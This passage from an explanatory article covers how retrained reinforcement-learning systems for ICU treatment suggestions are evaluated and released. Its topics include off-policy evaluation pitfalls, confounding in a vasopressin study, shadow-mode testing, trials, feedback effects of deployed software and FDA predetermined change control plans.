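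Learning from the response also does not address the choice of goal. If a bolus raises stroke volume by 15 per cent in a patient who didn't need more blood flow, AFM will count it as a success.

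## Testing and releasing a retrained system

Retraining produces new software, and the old version's test results don't apply to it. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) argues that a policy's high score on past records is not evidence that it will improve care. Zhao sets out a sequence of tests that ends with monitoring after release, which the table adapts to treatment suggestions.

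| Test | What it can rule out | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on past records | Policies that recommend treatments doctors have hardly ever tried, or that score badly where the records are plentiful | Whether patients would do better |
| Silent running beside real care | Missing data, late readings and absurd doses | How clinicians would respond |
| Simulation with planted errors | A display that leads clinicians to accept obvious mistakes | How they respond on a busy ward after hundreds of suggestions |
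| Randomised or stepped-wedge trial | A large effect on patients, good or bad | Rare harms, or the effect of later versions |
| Monitoring after release | A large, lasting change in doses, overrides or outcomes | Whether the software caused a change |

The first three tests don't alter anyone's treatment, so a developer can reject a bad version before it reaches a patient.

### Estimating results from old records

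The simplest way to value a policy would be to treat many patients with it and average the results, as *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate that average from patients whose doctors were following their own judgement. One common method, importance weighting, counts some patients more heavily than others:

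weight = probability that the new policy gives this treatment ÷ probability that doctors gave it

Suppose 100 sepsis patients had similar readings. Doctors started a vasopressor early in 20 of them, and 16 survived. They waited in the other 80, and 56 survived, so overall survival was 72 per cent. The new policy would start the drug early in everyone. Each patient who got it early has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, and each of the others has a weight of 0. The 16 survivors who got the drug early count as 80, so the policy's estimated survival is 80 per cent.

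That estimate uses the results of only 20 patients. If two more of them had died, both the estimate and overall survival under the doctors would have been 70 per cent, and the policy would not have appeared better.

The problem grows with each decision, because the method multiplies the weights together. If doctors happen to agree with a policy 70 per cent of the time at each four-hour step, they will agree with it at all 12 steps over two days in only about 14 patients out of 1,000. Researchers report how much usable data remains as the effective sample size:

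effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Ten patients with equal weights count as ten, but if one has a weight of 10 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, they count as about three.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) gives an example from 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Although the policy chose among six combinations of drugs, mostly to prevent clots, and made only two decisions per patient, the effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21 per cent of the total.

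### How a poor policy can get a good score

A policy of never treating critically ill patients could score well under importance weighting, according to *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021). Doctors treat nearly all such patients, so almost all of those who died had been treated. Because their care doesn't match the policy, their weights fall towards zero and most of the deaths drop out of the calculation.

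Which policy ranks highest can also depend on the evaluation method. *Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of learned treatment policies, reported more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The rankings varied with the evaluation method and with how the researchers set up the problem, and in some cases choosing treatments at random scored better than the learned policy.

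Rhee found a subtler fault in the reward itself. Because so few patients counted under importance weighting, he used a method that trains a separate model to predict a fixed policy's results. With a reward based mainly on disability three months after the stroke, the learned policy seemed slightly better than the doctors, by 0.0069 points. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which looks like firm evidence.

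However, disability at three months depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, then rewarded the policy only for results better than predicted. The gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. He estimated that this correction could also remove up to about 27 per cent of a real treatment effect, but that loss alone would have left a gain of about 0.0074.

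He also found that scoring a policy with the same value estimates it was trained to maximise made the apparent gain 5 to 131 times larger than scoring it with the separate model. A hospital should therefore ask a developer which method produced its figure and, if the method used weights, what the effective sample size was.

Some faults are easier to find by testing how the policy reacts to changes. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes making controlled changes to a patient's readings and comparing the policy's response with sepsis guidelines. For example, a tester could lower the blood pressure from 70 to 55 mmHg, keep the other readings the same, and check that the suggested vasopressor dose doesn't fall.

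### The vasopressin study

The most prominent recent evaluation of this kind is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It examines when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors may add when norepinephrine isn't enough. The researchers used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a policy that recommends, each hour, either starting vasopressin or waiting. They then compared its recommendations with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

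| | Doctors | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock to starting | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When doctors' care matched the policy, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The doctors treated these patients between 2008 and 2020 without seeing the policy's suggestions, so this shows agreement with the policy rather than whether doctors would follow it.

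The match was also hour by hour, so an hour counted as agreement if the doctor didn't start vasopressin and the policy didn't recommend starting it. Among 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy recommended it, only 338 (14 per cent) started it in the recommended hour. The odds ratio can't be read as the result of giving vasopressin to 87 per cent of patients, because fewer than 50 per cent received it in each of the three outside datasets. Under the policy, at least 5,698 of the 10,217 patients would have received vasopressin that their doctors never gave them.

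Confounding could produce an odds ratio like this even if the timing of vasopressin made no difference. For example, 1,000 patients might be in well-staffed units, where 20 per cent die, and another 1,000 in overstretched units, where 40 per cent die. Staff in the first group of units would notice changes sooner, so their care might match the policy for 60 per cent of patients, compared with 40 per cent in the second.

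| | Well-staffed units | Overstretched units | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care matched the policy | 600 patients, 120 deaths | 400 patients, 160 deaths | 28% |
| Care differed from the policy | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 240 deaths | 32% |

The odds ratio is 0.83, very close to the published figure, even though the drug had no effect. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that patients who received vasopressin earlier may have been receiving closer attention. Their data also did not include the source of the infection or when doctors treated that source, for instance by draining an abscess.

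The researchers calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that such a hidden factor would have to be associated with both matching care and death by a ratio of at least 1.46 to explain the whole result. In the example the ratios are 1.5 and 2, so fairly ordinary differences between units would be enough. When they added hospital and unit characteristics to the analysis of one dataset, the odds ratio was 0.87 and the confidence interval (0.75 to 1.01) just included no effect.

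The result also depended on choices made in training. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave the parts of the reward equal weight. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical review of the study, questions the original weights. The reward gave 1 point for each hour survived and subtracted 20 for death. Leaving aside the smaller rewards, a patient who left intensive care alive after 24 hours would score 24, the same as one who died there after 44 hours.

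Some evidence supports the policy. The association appeared across hospitals with quite different practices, and checks designed to produce a false association didn't produce one. Simple rules, such as starting vasopressin whenever lactate passed 4 mmol/L, did worse than the doctors, so the policy seems to have learned more than a single threshold. But according to The Bottom Line, previous randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. The study is a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin, which Kalimouttou and colleagues say would be needed for bedside use, but it isn't enough to justify releasing the policy.

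### Looking for decisions on which doctors already differ

A policy that departs less from normal practice is easier to evaluate. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for groups of similar patients who had received different treatments (fluid, a vasopressor, both or neither). Starting with 102,844 hourly time points, they found 19 such groups, which they call decision regions. Their policy makes recommendations only in these regions and follows usual practice everywhere else.

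This leaves far more usable data. The effective sample size was between 705 and 785, depending on the reward, compared with 1,000 for current practice. In other attempts using the same data, it was a few hundred patients at most. The policies scored better than current practice under all three rewards, although Zhang and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't prove a policy is effective or even safe.

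Nineteen regions are also few enough for a doctor to review. In one region, patients had borderline low blood pressure but otherwise reassuring readings. Doctors tended to give them vasopressors, while two of the three policies recommended no treatment, which the researchers considered reasonable. More worryingly, two policies also recommended no treatment in the two regions with the most severe hypotension, possibly because most of those patients were likely to do badly whatever doctors did, so the policies learned that treatment gained little. A reviewer could remove that advice before it affected any patient.

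When doctors disagree about treatment, one may have noticed something the record doesn't contain, so their patients can't be assumed to be interchangeable. The disagreement also may not reveal which treatment is better. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models to predict how sepsis would progress over 6 to 18 hours in 33,779 patients. The models did almost as well without knowing what fluid and vasopressor doses the patients would receive. Doctors' doses were hard to predict, so their dosing did vary, but apparently without much measurable effect on the patients.

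Park and colleagues concede that a better model might find an effect where theirs did not. If their result holds, though, retraining on more records of the same kind will mostly fit the policy to noise. Decision regions would then be most useful for choosing what to test in a trial.

### Silent running and simulation

During silent running, software reads live patient data and logs its suggestions, but staff don't see them. This exposes faults that don't appear in tidy research data, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours late or a pump that reports its dose in different units. A hospital can run the old and new versions of a retrained system together. If they agree on 940 of 1,000 suggestions, reviewers can concentrate on the other 60, including any that the new version has stopped making.

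Silent running can't test a whole course of treatment. If the software would have withheld fluid at noon but the doctor gave a litre, its four o'clock suggestion is for a patient who has had the litre. Patients may never reach the states that following the software's advice would have led to.

The AI Clinician, Imperial College London's sepsis policy, was due to go through this stage. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes simulation studies followed by "shadow mode" in two NHS trusts. In a second stage, clinicians would see the recommendations, and researchers would assess whether the clinicians found the tool acceptable and whether it was ready for clinical trials. The ethics committee gave a favourable opinion in January 2022.

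The study's current status is unclear. One registry copy of the Imperial College London entry, last updated in October 2023, gives a planned enrolment of 15 patients, an estimated end date of August 2024 and a status of "unknown". Another copy lists the study as still enrolling. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a follow-on study, with the software running in real time in intensive care, as not yet recruiting. None of these entries reports results. A study of 15 patients could reveal frequent technical faults, but it would have a 46 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in 20.

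Simulation can test whether clinicians notice the system's errors. Testers should plant the mistakes that retraining might introduce, as well as the extreme doses used in earlier experiments. For example, if developers retrained the system on boluses that anaesthetists had cut from 250 ml to 100 ml, they should test whether clinicians notice when it suggests too little fluid.

A different approach is to have clinicians judge plans without knowing who made them. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol for such a study of AVA, software for ventilated patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The researchers plan to recruit 350 clinicians from six US hospitals. Each will read nine written cases, each with a treatment plan that comes at random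 from AVA or from the patient's real clinicians. According to the protocol, results are expected in 2026, and none appear to have been published yet.

The main outcome is whether participants can tell which plans came from the AI. This is a questionable test of safety, because an AI that copied doctors' common mistakes would pass and one that found a better treatment might fail. Participants will also rate how safe and appropriate each plan is, and those ratings should be more useful to a hospital.

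### Testing the new version on patients

Only a trial can show whether patients do better. Hospitals can randomise individual patients or switch to the software at randomly chosen times, as in the stepped-wedge trial of AFM. If the software cut sepsis mortality from 40 to 35 per cent, a trial randomising individual patients would need about 2,900 patients for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If doctors followed only half of the suggestions, it would need about four times as many, because ignored suggestions reduce the measured effect, as ignored blood pressure alerts do.

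The software version must stay fixed during the trial. Otherwise, the result will be an average over several versions, and the hospital can't be sure of getting any of them again. For a retrained system, the comparison group should usually have the old version, because a trial against no software could show a benefit that the old version already provided.

### How a released system changes its own data

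Once clinicians see suggestions, their records no longer show what they would have chosen on their own. Suppose that before the software was introduced, doctors chose a 250 ml bolus for 40 per cent of patients in a particular clinical state. The software then suggests it every time, and the share rises to 70 per cent. A developer who retrains on the new records will find that doctors strongly prefer 250 ml, although much of that preference came from the software. Measured agreement will also rise from 40 to 70 per cent without any improvement in the advice.

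If clinicians nearly always follow the suggestions, the records will contain few cases of the alternatives. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 patients received the vasopressor early. If only 2 had, each would have needed a weight of 50, and one death would have changed estimated survival by 50 percentage points.

Successful warnings create the opposite problem. Suppose an index warns of hypotension in 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop it without treatment. If staff act on the warnings and prevent 40 of those cases, the record shows 100 warnings followed by only 20 cases. A system that was right 60 per cent of the time then appears to be right only 20 per cent of the time. Software retrained on this record would underestimate the risk and warn less often, and more patients would develop hypotension.

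If developers log the suggestion shown, the software version and the treatment given, they can separate care that the software could have influenced from care that it couldn't. When a clinician follows a suggestion, developers can still learn from how the patient responded, but they shouldn't count the clinician's choice as independent support for the treatment.

The log can't show what would have happened without the suggestions, so the hospital also needs a comparison group. It could switch suggestions off for a randomly chosen 5 per cent of patients, who would get ordinary care. With 10,000 patients a year, this would provide 500 whose treatment the software hadn't directly influenced. Randomising whole patients is better than randomising single prompts, because one bolus affects whether the next prompt appears. Withholding suggestions is defensible only while nobody knows whether they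 help, and established safety alarms should stay on for every patient.

Where reviewers judge two treatments equally good, the software could choose at random which one to suggest, and the clinician could still override it. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the developer doesn't have to estimate the probabilities from doctors' habits. Comparing all the patients assigned to each suggestion, including those whose doctors declined it, gives a fair estimate of the effect of suggesting one treatment instead of the other. Zhao describes a similar design, the micro-randomised trial, which researchers have used for phone messages that encourage healthy behaviour. Randomising doses for very sick patients would need ethical approval and much stronger evidence that the options are equally good.

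### Agreeing on future changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Under FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The table shows what a plan for learning from overrides would need to cover.

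| Part of the plan | What it would have to specify |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Which suggestions may change and by how much, such as the timing of fluid prompts but not the choice of drug |
| Protocol: data | Which overrides count as clinical disagreement, who classifies them, and how developers treat followed and unseen suggestions |
| Protocol: retraining | How often to retrain, and how much weight each clinician's choices get |
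| Protocol: testing | Pass marks set beforehand, results for each group of patients, and a review of suggestions the new version no longer makes |
| Protocol: release | Which units get the update first, what clinicians learn about it, and how to restore the old version |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together |

The pass marks should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one. If a plan allowed each update to be up to 1 percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall by 10 points over ten updates without any of them failing.

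Such a plan best suits changes that developers can check thoroughly without patients. For example, engineers can use recordings with known faults to test a rule that blocks fluid prompts when the pulse signal is poor. A new policy for starting vasopressin is a poor candidate because no test on records can establish that it saves lives. The changes must also keep the device within its authorised use, so a company couldn't use the plan to turn a fluid recommender into a vasopressor recommender.

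Zhao recommends monitoring after release that covers suggested treatments, overrides, data quality and outcomes, including outcomes for different groups of patients. Large changes should lead to a review, a return to the old version or a new trial. Rare harms take a long time to appear. If an update seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a hospital must treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A hospital that withdraws an update should mark the records made while it was in use, so that developers don't train the next version on treatments the faulty one suggested.
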